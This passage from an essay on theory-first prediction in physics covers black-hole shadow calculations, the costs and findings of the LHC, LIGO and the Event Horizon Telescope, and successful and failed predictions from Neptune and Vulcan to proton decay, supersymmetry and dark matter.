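Roger Penrose answered this in 1965 with a theorem that does not assume any symmetry. A flash of light from the surface of an ordinary sphere forms one front that expands outwards and another that shrinks inwards. If enough mass is packed inside, both fronts shrink, and Penrose called such a surface trapped. He proved that once a trapped surface forms, the paths of some light rays must end, however irregular the star is, provided that matter has no negative energy. The theorem does not show that real stars form trapped surfaces, or that the singularity is always hidden from outside.

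*Half century of black-hole theory* contrasts this long resistance with the quick acceptance of the positron. One likely reason for the difference is that the positron left tracks that physicists could photograph, while astronomers had no good candidate for a black hole until the 1960s.

### The predicted shadow

Theorists had worked out what a black hole should look like long before anyone could photograph one. A light ray that comes no closer to a non-rotating black hole than a distance r would have missed the centre by

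b = r/√(1 − r_s/r)

if it had travelled in a straight line. The smallest possible value of b is 2.6 r_s, when r is 1.5 r_s. Rays aimed closer than this fall in, so against a bright background the black hole appears as a dark disc about 2.6 times as wide as the hole itself. James Bardeen calculated the outline for a rotating black hole in 1973. His paper was hardly noticed at the time, according to *Imaging black holes* (2018).

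Jean-Pierre Luminet then calculated how a black hole would look with a thin disc of hot gas around it. *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) describes how he computed several thousand light paths on a punched-card computer and drew the image by hand, dot by dot. In the picture, which he published in 1978 and 1979, gravity bends light from the back of the disc up and over the hole. One side is much brighter because the gas there is moving towards the viewer at nearly the speed of light.

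The dark area in Luminet's picture is the gap inside the disc. He had to assume where the gas ends, so the size of the gap depends on that assumption as well as on general relativity. Bardeen's outline depends only on the black hole's mass, its rotation and the direction it is seen from, which made it the better target for the Event Horizon Telescope, whose first image appeared in 2019.

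## What did confirmation cost at the LHC, LIGO and the Event Horizon Telescope?

In 1919 a few astronomers with three telescopes tested Einstein's prediction about starlight. The tests of the Higgs boson, gravitational waves and the shadow of a black hole took hundreds or thousands of people and decades of work. CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) partly to find the Higgs boson. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for most of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). The Event Horizon Telescope linked existing radio telescopes to image the shadow.

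All three projects succeeded, but most specialists had already expected the predictions to be right, so the money bought only a little extra certainty about them. Physicists learned much more about quantities that theorists could not calculate, such as the mass of the Higgs boson.

| | LHC | LIGO | Event Horizon Telescope |
|---|---|---|---|
| From prediction to result | 48 years (1964–2012) | 99 years (1916–2015) | 46 years (1973–2019) |
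| Construction | 14 years from approval to first beam | 9 years for the first version, 7 for the second | about 19 years of development |
| Building cost | 6.5 billion Swiss francs | $205 million for the second version alone | $35 million, without the telescopes |
| Yearly running cost | 1.1 billion francs | $45 million | no separate figure; telescopes lend a few weeks a year |
| People | about 6,000 | over 900 | about 300 |
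| What they measured | a particle with a mass of 125 GeV | a change of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres in the length of a 4-kilometre arm | a ring 42 millionths of an arcsecond wide |

### What the figures include

By CERN's breakdown, building the LHC cost 4.98 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator, 1.36 billion for CERN's share of the detectors and 0.17 billion for its share of the computing. These figures include staff as well as materials, but not what other institutes spent on the detectors. Reusing the tunnel dug for the previous collider, LEP, kept the cost down, and CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* explains that this was the plan from the start. Adding the running costs for 2009 to 2012 brings the total to roughly 10 billion francs by the time of the Higgs discovery, when a franc was worth about a dollar.

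NSF puts the cost of Advanced LIGO, the version that made the first detection, at $205 million. Partners abroad contributed equipment, including a German laser. According to LIGO (2022), NSF had spent about $1.4 billion by then on construction, upgrades, operations and research grants. NSF planned to spend $45 million a year on operations and maintenance, and it has also given $7–8 million a year to the scientists who use the data.

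The Event Horizon Telescope looks cheap because other projects had paid for its most expensive parts, the telescopes. NSF's *Event Horizon Telescope* (2022) lists $28 million in 22 awards over 19 years, and John Templeton Foundation's *Templeton-backed scientists unveil first-ever image of black hole* adds a $7.2 million grant. The work this money funded included data recorders and analysis. The telescopes have their own research programmes, and the ALMA array in Chile alone cost about $1.4 billion.

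The headcounts are also not quite comparable. The LHC figure covers the scientists in ATLAS and CMS, the two teams that found the Higgs boson, but not the engineers who built the accelerator. The LIGO figure is for its scientific collaboration in the late 2010s, and the Event Horizon Telescope figure comes from a 2026 report.

### Why the instruments had to be so large

Higgs bosons are extremely rare. *Fast Facts*, a fact sheet on the LHC, lists up to 31 million crossings of proton bunches per second, up to 20 collisions per crossing, and an expected yield of one Higgs boson every 2.5 seconds, or about one in 1.5 billion collisions. The proportion was two to three times smaller in 2011 and 2012, when the LHC ran at lower energy. Only about one Higgs boson in 440 decays into two photons, which was one of the clearest signs of the particle.

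The experimenters therefore needed an enormous number of collisions, but they could not keep most of the data. At 1.5 megabytes per crossing, a detector would produce over 46 terabytes a second. CERN had a 100-petabyte archive after the first run, and data at that rate would fill it in well under an hour, so fast electronics had to select which crossings to record.

LIGO's task is difficult because the effect it measures is so small. A laser beam splits in two and travels down two arms at right angles, each 4 kilometres long. Mirrors send the light back, and when a gravitational wave makes one arm longer than the other, the returning beams no longer line up. The first wave LIGO detected changed the length of an arm by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or about 1/400 of the width of a proton. Longer arms change by more, which is why LIGO needs kilometres of vacuum pipe. According to LIGO's *Facts*,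 NSF funded the project in the early 1990s, when much of the necessary technology did not exist, and knew that it might well fail.

The first version of LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. NSF reports that Advanced LIGO was about four times as sensitive by September 2015. A gravitational wave weakens in proportion to the distance from its source, so the new detectors could pick up the same kind of event about four times as far away. They covered about 4³ = 64 times the volume of space, so one day of observing was equivalent to about two months with the old detectors.

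The first signal arrived within days. LIGO's two sites, in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded it seven milliseconds apart, which is consistent with a wave crossing the United States at the speed of light. According to *The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO)*, the signal came from two black holes, 29 and 36 times as massive as the Sun, that merged about 1.3 billion years ago. The team spent months checking the signal before announcing it in February 2016.

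For the Event Horizon Telescope, the problem was resolution. The smallest angle a telescope can resolve is roughly the wavelength it observes divided by its width. At a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, a telescope as wide as the Earth can resolve

1.3 mm / 12,742 km ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians,

or about 21 microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond). The target was the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, which has 6.5 billion times the Sun's mass and is 55 million light-years away, according to NSF's *Astronomers capture first image of a black hole*. A dark disc 5.2 times as wide as its Schwarzschild radius would appear about 40 microarcseconds across, the size of an orange on the Moon. Even an array as large as the Earth can therefore only just resolve it.

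Seven of the array's eight telescopes observed M87 together in April 2017 (the galaxy never rises at the South Pole, where the eighth stands), and the team published the image two years later. Because the telescopes cannot combine their signals while observing, they record the radio waves with precise time stamps, and computers compare the recordings afterwards. NSF's *Downloading data from black holes* gives the recording speed as 64 gigabits per second, which is 29 terabytes an hour.

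Theory made some of this work easier. Most of LIGO's searches compare the data with waveforms calculated from general relativity. A real signal matches its waveform over many cycles while the noise averages out, so these searches can find weaker signals. On 29 June 2024, three of them found a signal, and noise would produce a similar one no more than about once in 40,000 years. A fourth search, which assumes very little about the shape of the waves, did not report it. Insight can reduce the number of observations or the sensitivity a project needs, but people still have to build the detector.

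### The LHC and LIGO in 2025 and 2026

CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 and is replacing 1.2 kilometres of the accelerator. The upgraded machine should start in 2030 and produce collisions at up to ten times the rate of the original design. Ten times as much data would shrink random errors by a factor of √10, or about three. Physicists could then measure rare processes, such as the production of two Higgs bosons at once, that might otherwise appear only as hints in the data.

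*GWTC-5.0* (LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, 2026) lists 390 probable signals up to January 2025, though the observing run continued until November 2025. (Virgo and KAGRA are detectors in Italy and Japan.) The list includes every candidate with at least an even chance of being real, so some of the 390 are probably noise. The 104 strongest of the 161 new signals all fit pairs of black holes, with no sign of a neutron star. The network now finds three or four signals a week while observing, according to SciTechDaily's *Astronomers Unveil Record-Breaking Haul of 161 New Black Hole Collisions*.

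The strongest signal so far, GW250114, arrived on 14 January 2025. It stood out from the noise about three times as clearly as the 2015 signal, although the two mergers were similar in mass and distance. Most of the improvement came from better detectors.

This clarity let researchers test Stephen Hawking's 1971 law that the total surface area of black holes can never shrink. The area of a black hole that does not rotate is proportional to the square of its mass. If two such holes of mass m merge into one of mass M, the law requires M² ≥ 2m², so M must be at least 1.41m. At most 29% of the original mass can then escape as gravitational waves. Black holes in real mergers rotate, which changes their areas, so researchers need to know both the masses and the rotation. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW250114*, estimated the areas before and after the merger from different parts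 of the signal and found that the event obeys Hawking's law.

A second test uses the new black hole's vibrations as it settles, like a struck bell. In general relativity, the black hole's mass and rotation determine the pitch of every tone and how fast it fades. One tone is therefore enough to calculate the mass and rotation, and any other tone has to agree with them. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025) reports that the tones agree and calls this the most stringent test of the theory from any single event. The result does not rule out every rival theory of gravity, because some predict the same kind of black hole.

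LIGO depends on NSF's budget, which Congress set at $8.75 billion for 2026. Kiraly (2026) reports in *You just saved NASA's budget* that this is only slightly less than before.

### A dispute about the first black hole image

The image of M87 was less secure than the other two discoveries. Each pair of telescopes measures only one piece of information about the image at a time, and seven telescopes make 21 pairs. Many images fit the data, so researchers must add assumptions to choose among them. In 2022 the astrophysicist Junichiro Makino of Kobe University and his colleagues began to publish doubts. They used one of the original team's techniques with slightly different assumptions and got a blob of radio emission without a ring.

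Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87*, reanalysed the data with a method that avoids one major source of error. The atmosphere and the equipment delay the waves at each telescope by an unknown amount, e. A comparison of telescopes 1 and 2 contains the error e₁ − e₂. Adding the comparisons around a triangle of three telescopes gives

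(e₁ − e₂) + (e₂ − e₃) + (e₃ − e₁) = 0,

so the errors cancel and only information about the source remains. Using quantities of this kind, the new analysis found a ring in data from three different years. Its width was 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds, in line with the original result.

Makino remains unconvinced, according to *标志性首张黑洞照片经得起检验* (李, 2026). He points out that the positions of the ring's bright spots depend on the method. Thyagarajan replies that different assumptions change the image slightly but that a ring appears each time. The ring now looks fairly secure because an independent group found it with a different method, but the bright spots are much less certain.

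Other researchers are using the array to study the gas around the black hole. Universe Today's *The Collaboration that Brought you the First Image of a Black Hole* describes 2021 observations showing that the ring does not account for all the radio emission. Some of the rest may come from the base of the jet of particles that M87's black hole drives into space. *New Images Reveal the Stunning Properties of the Black Hole* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 another team published the first comparison of the region's structure at two radio frequencies.

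### Answers, numbers and surprises

The LHC gave the clearest answer of the three. Nobody had direct evidence of the Higgs boson before 2012, and some serious theories did not include one. LIGO's detection did less to settle whether gravitational waves exist, because astronomers had observed the orbit of the Hulse–Taylor pulsar shrinking at the predicted rate for decades.

The ring around M87's black hole was a weaker test of general relativity than it seems, because the ring's predicted size depended on the black hole's mass. Before the image, astronomers had estimated that mass at about 6 billion Suns from the motions of stars and about 3.5 billion from the motions of gas. Those masses imply shadows about 38 and 21 microarcseconds wide. The image agreed with the larger value, but astronomers could have reconciled a much smaller ring with general relativity by accepting the lower mass.

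The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way provides a better test, because astronomers know its mass and distance well from the orbits of nearby stars. The expected shadow is about 53 microarcseconds wide. The Event Horizon Telescope's image, published in 2022, shows a ring about 52 microarcseconds wide, which agrees within the uncertainties. Gas orbits this smaller black hole in minutes, so the image changes during a night's observation. NSF's *Image of Sgr A* reports that the analysis took about 100 million processor-hours, or more than 11,000 years on a single processor.

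Much of what the projects learned came from measuring quantities that theory had left open. The LHC measured the mass of the Higgs boson and how strongly it interacts with other particles. The image of M87 helped decide between the two estimates of the black hole's mass. LIGO measured how often black holes merge. Estimates of that rate published in 2010 had spanned a factor of about 3,000. General relativity predicts what a merger looks like, but the number of mergers depends on how stars live and die.

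There were also surprises. Few astronomers had expected the first signal to come from black holes as heavy as 29 and 36 Suns, which were well above the masses of the black holes known from X-ray observations. With more signals, a pattern has begun to appear in the chirp mass, the combination of the two masses that LIGO measures best:

(m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5).

Tiwari (2026), in *The Chirp-Mass Ladder*, finds peaks in the distribution of chirp masses at about 7.5, 14 and 27 solar masses, each roughly double the one before. The 2015 merger had a chirp mass of 28 solar masses. The simplest explanation is that black holes merge repeatedly, with the product of one merger taking part in the next. Tiwari had expected a further peak near 19 on this basis, and it has appeared in the new data. But repeated mergers should also affect how fast the black holes rotate, and this effect is not clear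 at every peak.

The LHC's surprises were more modest. CERN counts more than 85 new hadrons, which are particles made of quarks. Physicists already had a theory of how quarks bind together, though it is hard to calculate which combinations will form and how heavy they will be. Many had hoped for entirely new kinds of particles, and the LHC has only set limits on those.

### Did the confirmations teach physicists much?

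One could object that specialists already believed these predictions and so learned little from these expensive projects. Counting evidence in bits supports this objection if the only question is whether the predictions were true. If a physicist in 2011 was 90% sure that the Higgs boson existed, its discovery supplied only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits.

The mass was worth far more. Before the LHC, it could have been anywhere between 114 and about 1,000 GeV. If every value in that range was equally likely, measuring it to within 0.6 GeV either way supplied

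log₂(886/1.2) ≈ 9.5 bits.

Someone who trusted the indirect estimate of 100 ± 30 GeV would have learned less, perhaps five bits, but still over thirty times as much as from the discovery alone. But the number of bits doesn't measure their importance, and whether the Higgs boson existed mattered more to the theory than the third digit of its mass.

Not everyone was sure that the Higgs boson would be found. Hawking had bet $100 that nobody would find it. Many theorists were also confident that the LHC would find other particles, which it has not found, and nobody could be certain before the experiment which of these expectations were right.

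LIGO also let physicists test Einstein's equations directly where gravity is very strong, which the earlier evidence for gravitational waves could not do. That evidence came from the Hulse–Taylor system, whose stars move at about a thousandth of the speed of light, whereas merging black holes reach about half of it. In August 2017, LIGO and Virgo detected two neutron stars merging, and satellites recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds later. The waves and gamma rays had travelled for about 130 million years, so gravitational waves and light move at the same speed to about one part in 10¹⁵. This ruled out several theories that modified gravity to explain why the universe's expansion is speeding up.

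The objection is strongest as an argument about price. Physicists could have confirmed the Higgs boson for much less money if they had known its mass. LEP fell only slightly short of the energy needed, so a somewhat more powerful LEP might have found the particle years earlier. Instead, CERN had to build a collider that could search up to about 1,000 GeV.

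## How often did theory-first predictions succeed or fail?

Nobody has counted how many well-argued predictions in physics turned out to be wrong, so there is no reliable success rate. The famous successes are a poor guide to it, because people remember them for succeeding. Some of the same theorists used much the same methods to make predictions that failed.

### One method and two planets

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the theory was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, then calculated where the planet had to be. John Couch Adams made a similar calculation in England. In Berlin on 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated, according to *The History of Astrometry* (2012).

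Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction correctly but overestimated its distance and mass. He put it about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, rather than 30, and made it about 36 times as heavy as the Earth, rather than 17. The errors partly cancelled, because a heavier planet farther away can pull on Uranus about as strongly as a lighter, nearer one.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which he put at 38 arcseconds per century. He again suggested unseen matter as the cause, this time between Mercury and the Sun. That December an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to tell him of having watched a small body cross the Sun. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) describes how Le Verrier examined Lescarbault's instruments in detail and presented the sighting to the French Academy of Sciences in January 1860. Le Verrier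 called the planet Vulcan.

Vulcan does not exist, and the planet Lescarbault described could not have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit even if it did. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) reports that Le Verrier put its mass at one seventeenth of Mercury's and its distance from the Sun at 0.14 times the Earth's. Such a planet would turn Mercury's orbit by only about one arcsecond per century. Other people also thought they had seen planets inside Mercury's orbit, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a list of supposed sightings from 1761 to 1865. Le Verrier still believed in Vulcan when he died in 1877.

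The alternative was to change the law of gravity. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) notes that Asaph Hall and Simon Newcomb tried this in the 1890s. If gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r², a nearly circular orbit turns by πδ radians per revolution. Explaining Mercury's anomaly this way requires δ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. But the same change would turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds per century, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out.

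Le Verrier's reasoning was about as good for Vulcan as for Neptune, and his success with Neptune made Vulcan more believable. An astronomer in 1860 could not have told from the argument alone that an unseen planet explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit but that explaining Mercury's would take a new theory of gravity.

### What prompted the successes

Physicists have started from several kinds of information when making predictions that others later confirmed.

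| Prediction | What prompted it | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | an anomaly in the orbit of Uranus | 1846 | 1846 |
| Neutrino | energy missing from beta decay | 1930 | 1956 |
| Omega-minus | a gap in a pattern of known particles | 1962 | 1964 |
| Charm quark | a decay that hardly ever happens | 1970 | 1974 |
| Magic-angle graphene | a calculation from known equations | 2011 | 2018 |

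In beta decay, a nucleus with one definite energy turns into another, so the emitted electron should always carry away the same amount of energy. James Chadwick found in 1914 that the amount varies. Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy, but in December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen, electrically neutral particle, now called the neutrino, carries away the rest. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated in 1934 that such a particle could cross about a thousand light-years of solid matter, and concluded that nobody would ever observe it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956 with tanks of water beside a nuclear reactor, a technology Pauli could not have foreseen. The reactor emitted so many neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos) that about three an hour reacted in the water.

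Theorists predicted the omega-minus by extending a pattern. By 1962 physicists knew of nine short-lived particles that seemed to belong to a group of ten. The nine fell into three sets with masses of about 1,232, 1,385 and 1,530 MeV, roughly 150 MeV apart. Murray Gell-Mann predicted that the tenth would have negative charge and a mass near 1,680 MeV. Experimenters at Brookhaven found it in early 1964, at 1,686 ± 12 MeV.

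Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani predicted the charm quark to explain why a particle called the neutral kaon almost never decays into two muons. The theory of the time, which had three quarks, implied that this decay should be much more common. A fourth quark would add a contribution of the opposite sign and nearly cancel the decay. The cancellation becomes less complete as the new quark gets heavier, so measurements of kaons also limited its mass. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used such measurements in 1974 to estimate a mass of about 1.5 GeV. That November two American teams announced a particle of 3.1 GeV, which turned out to consist of a charm quark and its antiquark.

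The magic angle in graphene was predicted from the known quantum mechanics of electrons. In 2011 Rafi Bistritzer and Allan MacDonald calculated what happens when one sheet of graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick, lies on another with a slight twist. They found that at about 1.05 degrees the electrons should almost stop moving, so that the forces between them dominate. In 2018 Pablo Jarillo-Herrero's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that samples twisted by about 1.1 degrees can become insulators or, when cooled to within 1.7 degrees of absolute zero, superconductors. The 2011 calculation had correctly picked out the angle but had not predicted the superconductivity.

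All these predictions stayed fairly close to what physicists had already measured. The omega-minus is about 10% heavier than the particles next to it in the pattern, and graphene had been in laboratories for years. Theorists have done worse when they extended their ideas much further beyond existing measurements.

### Proton decay

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Glashow proposed that the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are parts of a single force. They based it on SU(5), the simplest gauge symmetry that can contain all three. The theory explained why the charges of the proton and the electron balance exactly, which had looked like a coincidence. It also implied that protons decay, usually into a positron and a neutral pion, by way of a very heavy force carrier. In units where ħ and c equal 1, the proton's lifetime is roughly

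τ ≈ M⁴ / (α²m⁵),

where M is the mass of the carrier, α the strength of the unified force and m the mass of the proton. Theorists can estimate M by calculating the energy at which the three forces become equally strong. With M = 5 × 10¹⁴ GeV and α = 1/40, the formula gives about 3 × 10³⁰ years. This relies on the known laws holding, with nothing new in between, up to energies a trillion times higher than any that experimenters had studied.

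Experimenters can test proton lifetimes far longer than the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years by watching many protons at once. A thousand tonnes of water contain about 3 × 10³² protons, so if a proton's lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 30 would decay each year. *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011) recounts that early predictions of 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ years prompted several groups to build detectors of about this size.

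*Proton decay* (2023), a review, says the simplest SU(5) theory predicts a proton lifetime of 10³⁰ to 10³¹ years. The best limit comes from Super-Kamiokande, a huge water tank under a Japanese mountain. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) reports that the lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion exceeds 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, at 90% confidence. That limit is 2,400 times the top of the predicted range. *With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link* puts the simplest theory's prediction as high as 10³² years, but the limit is still 240 times longer.

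Theorists responded by modifying the theory, and many added supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner with a different spin. *Proton Decay and Cosmology Strongly Constrain the Minimal SU(5) Supergravity Model* (Lopez, Nanopoulos and Pois, 1992) predicted a proton lifetime of at most about 10³³ years, a Higgs boson lighter than about 100 GeV and certain partner particles below 165 or 225 GeV, depending on the strength of the strong force. The Higgs boson is heavier than that, and nobody has found the partners. *Not Even Decoupling Can Save Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)* (Murayama and Pierce, 2001) concluded that Super-Kamiokande had already ruled out the simplest supersymmetric version of the theory by looking for a different decay, into a kaon and an antineutrino.

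Experiments have not ruled out every version of the theory. *Proton decay* lists one family of SU(5) theories with lifetimes anywhere from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ years, a range that experiments have only partly excluded. Experimenters could refute the original theory's prediction within a decade. Later versions are harder to refute, mainly because they predict the lifetime less precisely.

The detectors were still worth building. Kamiokande and another proton-decay detector, IMB in Ohio, recorded neutrinos from an exploding star in 1987. In 1998, Super-Kamiokande showed that neutrinos change from one type to another, which means they have mass.

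### Supersymmetry at the LHC

Supersymmetry also seemed to solve a problem with the Higgs boson. Quantum corrections should make the particle far heavier than it is unless large contributions happen to cancel to many decimal places. In a supersymmetric theory, the partners' contributions have the opposite sign and cancel most of the corrections. The remainder grows with the square of the partners' masses, so the solution works well only if the partners are not much heavier than about 1 TeV. Many physicists expected to find partners at the LHC because they thought such delicate cancellations needed an explanation, an idea called "naturalness".

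*Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) reports that the CMS team excluded gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, up to 2.35 TeV. It also excluded the partners of quarks up to 1.43 TeV and those of the W, Z and Higgs bosons up to 1.23 TeV. *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (2025) reports that the ATLAS Collaboration excluded gluinos below 2.25 TeV and partners of quarks up to 1.7 TeV. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (2026) reports no significant excess so far in any of its analyses of data from the LHC's latest run.

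These are the highest limits, and each assumes a simplified theory in which the particles decay in a particular way. Lighter partners that decay differently could have gone undetected. *Prospects for supersymmetry at high luminosity LHC* (2025) argues, perhaps correctly, that natural supersymmetry mainly requires light partners of the Higgs boson, with masses of about 100 to 350 GeV, which are hard to detect. Supersymmetry does not fix the partners' masses, so the LHC cannot refute it. But the expectation that the partners would appear once the LHC reached these energies has failed.

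### Dark matter

Astronomers need unseen matter, called dark matter, to explain the motions of galaxies and the growth of structure in the universe. As with Uranus and Mercury, the alternative is to change the law of gravity. The case for dark matter is much stronger than the case for Vulcan was, because several independent kinds of observation support it, but they do not show what it is.

For decades the favourite candidate for dark matter was the WIMP, or weakly interacting massive particle. If such particles formed in the early universe and destroyed one another at a rate typical of the weak force, about the right amount of dark matter would remain today. Supersymmetry, which theorists had developed for other reasons, also predicted a suitable particle. Agreement between two arguments like these can make both seem right.

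Experimenters look for WIMPs that strike atomic nuclei in underground detectors. They express the chance of a collision as a cross-section, the effective area of the target. A WIMP that interacts through the Z boson in the simplest way would have a cross-section of around 10⁻³⁹ square centimetres per proton or neutron. The best current upper limit comes from LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a detector in South Dakota that contains ten tonnes of liquid xenon. *Hunting dark matter* (Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres for a WIMP of 40 GeV, about 450 million times smaller than the Z-boson value. WIMPs with cross-sections below the limit remain possible.

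DAMA/LIBRA, an Italian experiment, has reported for more than two decades a signal that rises and falls each year, a pattern dark matter might produce. Kahlhoefer and colleagues do not count this as a detection because, under most common assumptions, other sensitive experiments contradict it.

In September 2026 the LZ team announced one unexplained event, in which a xenon nucleus recoiled with about 248 thousand electronvolts of energy. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Detect a Mysterious Signal That Could Be Dark Matter* puts the significance at 2.6 standard deviations, or about a 0.5% chance that known processes are responsible, and quotes the team's spokesperson: "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter." The simplest WIMPs would also have caused many lower-energy recoils, which LZ has not seen. According to the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, the team already has at least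 three times as much data as it analysed. If such events are equally frequent in the remaining data, it should contain two or three more.

### Einstein after 1915

Einstein spent roughly the last thirty years of his life looking for a theory to unite gravity with electromagnetism. He tried adding a fifth dimension, then a new way of comparing directions at distant points, then a metric with additional components. In 1929 Pauli predicted that Einstein would abandon the second approach within a year. Einstein took a little longer, and in 1932 he wrote to Pauli that Pauli had been right.

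None of Einstein's attempts at a unified field theory led to a confirmed prediction. General relativity had convinced him to trust mathematical simplicity, but he now had far less physical evidence to check his ideas against. He had no fact linking gravity to electromagnetism in the way that the equal fall of all bodies had linked gravity to acceleration. He also left out the nuclear forces and hoped that quantum mechanics would follow from the finished theory. Yudkowsky treats Einstein's run of early successes as evidence that he wasn't just lucky, but a fair account of Einstein's method has to include the three decades he spent on these attempts.

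### Why the failures are hard to count

In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that the historical record favours successful predictions. He calls this "a priority bias" and tells readers never to forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed. A commenter asked what percentage of the scientists who tried Einstein's method were right. Nobody can calculate that percentage, partly because failed ideas often go unpublished, and partly because it is unclear whether the many versions of SU(5) count as one theory or dozens.

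One can reduce the bias by choosing theorists first and then looking at their failures as well as their successes.

| Theorist | Confirmed | Wrong or never confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Le Verrier | Neptune | Vulcan |
| Einstein | bending of starlight, gravitational waves | unified field theories |
| Dirac | positron, anti-proton | isolated magnetic poles |
| Glashow | Z boson, charm quark | proton decay as SU(5) predicts |

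This record is good, but it overstates how often such predictions succeed, because all four men are famous for their successes. A fairer sample would include everyone who tried to solve the same problem. In December 2015 the two large LHC teams reported a slight excess of photon pairs with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, and theorists wrote roughly 500 papers to explain it. The excess disappeared the following August when more data came in, so it supported none of the new particles proposed in those papers.

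Something similar is happening with the LZ event. *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* (2026) cites more than a dozen papers from September 2026 alone that try to explain it. They propose several kinds of dark matter and, in one case, disappearing neutrons. Bose, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LUX-ZEPLIN's Stairway to Heaven*, have already ruled out large ranges of mass for some of these explanations, because the Sun would capture such particles, which would then destroy one another and produce neutrinos that detectors on Earth have not seen. *Modular S4 Inverse Seesaw at the LZ High-Recoil Frontier* (2026) notes that one supersymmetric explanation fits again if its particle is heavier. If the event turns out to be dark matter, one of these papers may look far-sighted, and few people will remember the others.

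### How the success rate changes the value of a test

Suppose theorists propose 1,000 elegant theories that are consistent with existing data. Suppose also that 95% of the right theories and 5% of the wrong ones pass a certain test.

| Share of theories that are right | Right theories that pass | Wrong theories that pass | Chance that a theory that passes is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 940.5 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
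| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

If 99% of such theories are right, researchers could skip the test and rarely be wrong. If half are right, a single test is very useful because it takes researchers from even odds to near certainty. If only 1% are right, a theory that passes one test is still probably wrong, and it must pass three independent tests of this quality to have an almost 99% chance of being right.

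Whether insight can replace a test therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured and that surely differs between kinds of prediction. In 2011 the Higgs boson belonged near the top of the table, because experiments had confirmed nearly everything else in the theory that predicted it. A typical explanation of a new anomaly belongs near the bottom or below it, which is one reason particle physicists require five standard deviations before they claim a discovery.

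### Is beauty evidence?

Dirac wrote in 1963 that it is more important for equations to be beautiful than to fit experiment, since a small discrepancy may disappear as the theory develops. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in her 2018 book *Lost in Math* that this attitude has misled her field. In her view, theorists have relied on simplicity, elegance and naturalness to choose among ideas, and decades of searches for proton decay, supersymmetric partners and WIMPs have found nothing.

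She also objects to naturalness on logical grounds. To call the Higgs boson's mass improbable, physicists would have to know how probable other masses were, and they have only one universe to observe. She recommends that theorists instead work on contradictions, either between a theory and the data or within a theory. The prediction of the neutrino fits this advice, and so does the argument that something had to appear near 1 TeV to keep probabilities from exceeding one.

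In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Steven Weinberg defended physicists' use of beauty to judge theories. He compared the physicist to a horse trainer who calls a horse beautiful because long experience has taught him which horses win. On this view, a sense of beauty summarises past evidence, much as Yudkowsky thinks Einstein used the older laws of physics. Defenders of naturalness add that the charm quark turned out to have about the mass needed to avoid a delicate cancellation in the behaviour of kaons. But a sense of beauty learned from tested theories may not be reliable for theories of unified forces, which concern energies that nobody has tested.

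The philosopher Richard Dawid gives a more systematic defence in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and no experiment has tested it directly. Dawid thinks physicists can still have reasons to trust such a theory. They may have searched hard for alternatives and found none, the theory may explain things it was not designed to explain, and similar theories in the same field may have succeeded before.

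Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger later showed that, under standard probability theory, failing to find alternatives to a theory can count as evidence for it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that only one workable theory exists and a 50% chance that there are ten, each equally likely to be right. A theory that physicists have already found then has a 55% chance of being right. Failing to find any alternatives raises this to 85% if physicists had only a 20% chance of missing all nine, but to just 57% if they had a 90% chance of missing them.

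So the argument is valid, but its strength depends on how good theorists are at finding alternatives, and they tend to overestimate this ability. Einstein thought he had shown that the *Entwurf* equations were the only ones possible, two years before he found better ones.

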